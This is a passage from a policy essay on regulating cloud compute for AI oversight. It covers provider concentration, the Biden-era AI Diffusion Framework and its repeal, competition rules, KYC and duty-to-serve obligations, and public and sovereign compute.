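A regulator can inspect each provider more often when there are few of them, and large providers can afford specialist compliance staff. Because the largest clouds are American, Congress could also bind most of the market with one statute instead of waiting for dozens of governments to pass their own.

One drawback is that the large cloud providers have a commercial stake in the AI developers they would oversee. *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a proposal by Ramzanali (2025) of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, points out that the hyperscalers' parent companies supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the firms that rent from them. Google is Anthropic's supplier, competitor and investor, and perhaps also its customer. If Google also had to decide whether Anthropic was safe to serve, it could slow down a rival and cite safety as the reason. It could do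 this even without refusing service. Ramzanali notes that large customers pay privately negotiated prices, so a provider can turn a customer away by quoting a high one.

Concentration also weakens the regulator's harshest penalty, suspending a provider's licence. Government agencies run on the big clouds, and outages have already grounded flights and halted public services, so nobody would believe a threat to suspend Amazon's licence. The same threat against a neocloud with 2,000 accelerators would be believable. A mistake in one hyperscaler's screening software would also affect a large part of the market at once.

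Other countries have a different complaint, which is that concentration makes them dependent on the United States. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate about 60% of the world's AI data centres. American officials may find that convenient, but a country such as Poland or Malaysia would be relying on foreign companies and a foreign regulator to decide who may build AI on its territory.

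### The Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule) a week before leaving office. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, but exempted companies based in the United States and 18 allies when they installed chips in those countries. Exporters to countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect refusal. All other countries, including Poland, Singapore and Yemen, fell into a middle tier where the limit on chips depended on the buyer.

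The main privilege was trusted-provider status, which expanded the validated end-user programme of October 2024. A company from the US or certain allied countries could apply for universal status, which let it build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the US and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. US companies also had to keep half of their controlled chips in the US. National status covered one named country at a time.

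The table gives the limits in H100-equivalents. The fixed limits come from *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The last two rows apply the 7% rule to two invented companies.

| Buyer | Most it could install in one middle-tier country |
|---|---|
| A customer buying a small amount | 1,699 a year, after notifying the government |
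| All other buyers without trusted status, combined | 49,901 through 2027 |
| A provider with national status | About 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
| A provider with universal status and 3 million chips | 210,000 |
| A provider with universal status and 100,000 chips | 7,000 |

The 7% rule applied equally to every company, but it let a hyperscaler build a frontier-scale cluster in Malaysia while limiting a mid-sized neocloud to one far below frontier scale. The neocloud could instead apply for national status in each country. To get either status, a company had to meet 19 requirements and win approval from four federal departments. CSIS judged that hyperscalers and neoclouds from the top tier already had most of the necessary security systems, while middle-tier firms would have to build them and also prove that they were cutting Chinese suppliers out of their supply chains.

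The Framework deliberately used market structure as a control. CSIS describes the aim as steering chips into "narrow, auditable corridors" instead of policing every data centre. Trusted providers would have had to screen their customers and notify the government when training an advanced model, requirements close to those of the cloud KYC rule that the Commerce Department never finished. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) identified a second purpose, which was to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

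Malaysia had the most to lose. CSIS cites a projection of about 3.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there by 2027, nearly half of it for advanced AI chips. At 1,400 watts for each H100, the chips allowed under the combined limit for firms without trusted status would have used about 70 megawatts, or 4% of the capacity planned for AI chips. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, expected to lease 628 megawatts in the country, which helps explain American officials' concern.

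### Who objected

Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have broken the 7% limit. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025), an Oracle executive, argued that ordinary cloud services use many GPUs harmlessly and that clusters big enough for frontier training draw too much power to hide. Glueck concluded that the government should find out who controls those clusters and who their customers are, and leave the rest alone. Oracle stood to gain from this policy, but the argument is sound for the largest training runs and resembles the case for thresholds and site inspections. It is weaker against smuggling, because chips can be moved in small lots.

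The European Commission objected as well, because the rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier. Members of the European Parliament complained that this divided the single market, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", as eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions* reported. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), another Washington think tank, endorsed the Framework's core security aims but worried about its complexity and told officials not to write rules they couldn't enforce.

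The most serious criticism of the AI diffusion rule came from *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which called it "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". The rule did favour those companies over foreign clouds, but the same analysis expected CoreWeave, Nebius and most other large neoclouds to be largely unharmed, since they could expand in allied countries and get licences elsewhere. Microsoft also pressed President Trump to change the rule, according to TipRanks' *Oracle Stock (ORCL) Slips as It Warns of Billion Dollar Blow*. A regulator that wants a short list of reliable firms will tend to pick the ones it already knows, so the result can look like capture even if nobody lobbied for it.

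### A rule that nobody enforced

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, citing the burden on industry and friction with middle-tier countries. The announcement could not itself repeal the rule, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in place and that the order not to enforce it was itself a rule that should have been sent to Congress.

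Replacing the Framework took much longer. The bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it within about two weeks, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The bureau formally repealed the Framework in November 2026 through its interim rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced the Framework.

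The new rule drops the worldwide tiers, the country limits and the controls on model weights, and focuses instead on who the customer is. Its licence requirement for serving Chinese-owned companies has an exception for systems that recommend products or posts. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

The new rule still favours American suppliers, because its licence requirement for five high-risk countries exempts US-headquartered buyers. But the exemption doesn't depend on size. A Texas neocloud with 5,000 chips qualifies just as Amazon does, so the rule doesn't favour a concentrated market.

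Some version of the tiers could return. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that if Washington controlled one group of countries at a time, smuggling would move to others, perhaps in Latin America, until officials tired of chasing it and returned to a simpler version of the tiers. Eighteen months later the new list included Brazil. The Framework clearly angered allies, but because it never operated, there is no evidence that funnelling chips through a few trusted firms would have caught more smugglers or hidden training runs.

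### Competition policy pulls the other way

Competition authorities were trying to open the market while American export officials were trying to narrow it abroad. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets cloud customers leave with no more than two months' notice and, in most cases, gives them a further 30 days to move. Providers may now charge only what the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all. The Act doesn't count penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early as switching charges, so it does little for a developer that has committed to paying Google for five years.

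In November 2025 the European Commission opened two inquiries into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should be designated "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on very large platforms with that status. Neither business meets the Act's usual numerical tests. The Commission aimed to finish both inquiries within about twelve months. In a third inquiry, with an eighteen-month timetable, it is examining whether the Act's duties suit cloud services.

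The UK investigation that found little switching ended in July 2025. It recommended that the Competition and Markets Authority consider early in 2026 whether to investigate Amazon and Microsoft for "strategic market status", a designation that would let the authority write conduct rules for each company. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission gathered evidence on cloud contracts in 2023, opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 and published a staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2025. None of these inquiries by itself changed the terms on which anyone rents compute.

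None of these measures includes AI oversight in its test. The Digital Markets Act's test is whether markets are fair and contestable. The UK investigation's was whether anything harmed competition, and the test in American antitrust law is similar. They treat AI as a market that cloud companies might distort. The Federal Trade Commission's staff worried that partnerships give cloud companies sensitive information about AI developers, and a screening rule would give those companies more. The Data Act might even hinder an American rule requiring reports on European customers, because cloud companies must guard non-personal data held in the EU against foreign governments' demands that conflict with European law.

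The remedies would probably do little to weaken oversight at the frontier, where data transfer fees are only a minor obstacle to switching providers. They would make it easier for a customer renting a few thousand accelerators to move after a provider refused it service, so authorities that promote switching for such customers should want providers to share information about refusals.

### A duty to serve and a duty to refuse

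Utility regulation could serve both aims. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply to AI the law that governs railways, telephones and electricity, which allows owners of essential infrastructure to be large but requires them to serve customers on equal terms. Ramzanali's plan would apply the same approach to the cloud and includes draft legislation. In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2025), Ramzanali compares the cloud's concentration with that of banking, telecommunications and air travel, which governments regulate heavily. The top three firms hold about two-thirds of the cloud market, compared with 35% of American commercial banking, 68% of fixed broadband and 63% of air travel.

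The plan has six parts: structural separation, neutrality, data portability, designation of the cloud as critical infrastructure, limits on ownership by foreign adversaries, and KYC duties. Structural separation means that the owner of an essential service may not also compete with the businesses that depend on it. It could also help oversight, which competition lawyers seldom consider. If Google had to split its cloud from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind would become a customer of the cloud business, and a KYC rule would then cover it. Separation would also remove Google's motive to favour its own laboratory, but DeepMind might lose the close fit between its models and Google's chips.

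Neutrality rules, which require cloud providers to accept customers, can coexist with know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to refuse some. Railways have long had to carry everyone's freight while also following safety rules on explosives. A customer refused for having the wrong paperwork can't claim unequal treatment, provided that the rule is public and every railway applies it.

If the rule leaves the decision to the provider and punishes it for guessing wrong, the provider may turn away innocent customers. Suppose a university start-up would bring in $1 million of profit, but the provider sees a 1% chance that it is a front for a barred company. If the fine is $200 million, the expected loss is $2 million, so the provider refuses, even though 99 of every 100 such customers are innocent. A duty to serve would force the provider to take customers on whom it expects to lose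 money. The law can avoid both problems by listing the required checks, protecting providers that carry them out from punishment for mistakes, and sending doubtful cases to a public official whose decision the customer can appeal. Banks had no such protection, and many dropped risky customers.

Portability rules need a similar exception. A customer that loses access for breaking a rule should be able to recover its files, but perhaps should not get back a partly trained model until an official has reviewed the case. Otherwise, a law meant to help customers switch from providers such as Amazon would also help a customer move its work before an investigation begins.

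### Public and sovereign compute

Governments can also own compute themselves. A public cluster gives developers an alternative if private clouds refuse them for selfish reasons, without adding another provider that profits from lax screening. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, which still depended on funding. The European Commission's 2025 plan for AI "gigafactories" is much larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips at each site. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 to 3.5 H100s, one site would have about half the compute that SpaceX's AI division used at the end of 2025.

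A public cluster large enough to train models above every current threshold would need to screen its users too. A public body has an advantage over a private one, because it usually has to give reasons for a refusal and defend them in court. But governments want their own AI companies to win, so an agency that both ran and policed a national cluster would have the same conflict of interest as a company reporting on itself.

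Sovereign compute means computing under a country's own control, in local data centres and often with local firms. Whyman (2025), in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum*, argues that such controls raise costs and slow growth. The invented provider with a $500 million annual fixed cost shows why costs rise. If it alone supplies 5 billion GPU-hours, each GPU-hour costs $1.60. If 20 countries each required their own provider, each provider would sell 250 million GPU-hours at a cost of $3.50 each. Countries can reduce this cost by running a hyperscaler's software in local data centres, but they would still depend on the hyperscaler.

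The Framework's critics feared that it would push countries this way. CSIS warned that middle-tier countries might drift away from American influence and build a modest AI industry of their own, partly on open-weight models, which the controls exempted. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the rule would disrupt training on Europe's public supercomputers. A government can inspect a local firm more easily than a foreign one, so sovereign clouds aren't necessarily bad for oversight. But an international rule would need the agreement of many more governments, some of which would own both the cloud provider and its customer.

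### What concentration would buy

The frontier end of the market is already concentrated without government intervention. At the small end, a government that wanted only five providers would have to close most of the roughly 200 neoclouds. That would cause difficulties for thousands of ordinary customers and still leave chips in universities, companies and other countries.

Deliberate concentration could make much difference only for jobs between those extremes, roughly a thousand to ten thousand accelerators. At that scale, a government could instead license every provider above a certain size and require them to tell each other which jobs they refuse. Licensing would take more inspectors than supervising five giants, but it would not give those five the power to block their competitors.

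Some conflict between openness and oversight would remain even under well-written rules. Officials who had to stop a training run immediately would rather call three companies than sixty, even if they had a registry. A government that expects to need such a power therefore has reason to worry about letting many companies operate very large clusters. It can address most of that worry by requiring every operator of such a cluster, whatever its size or nationality, to keep a contact on duty and a tested way to cut off a customer.
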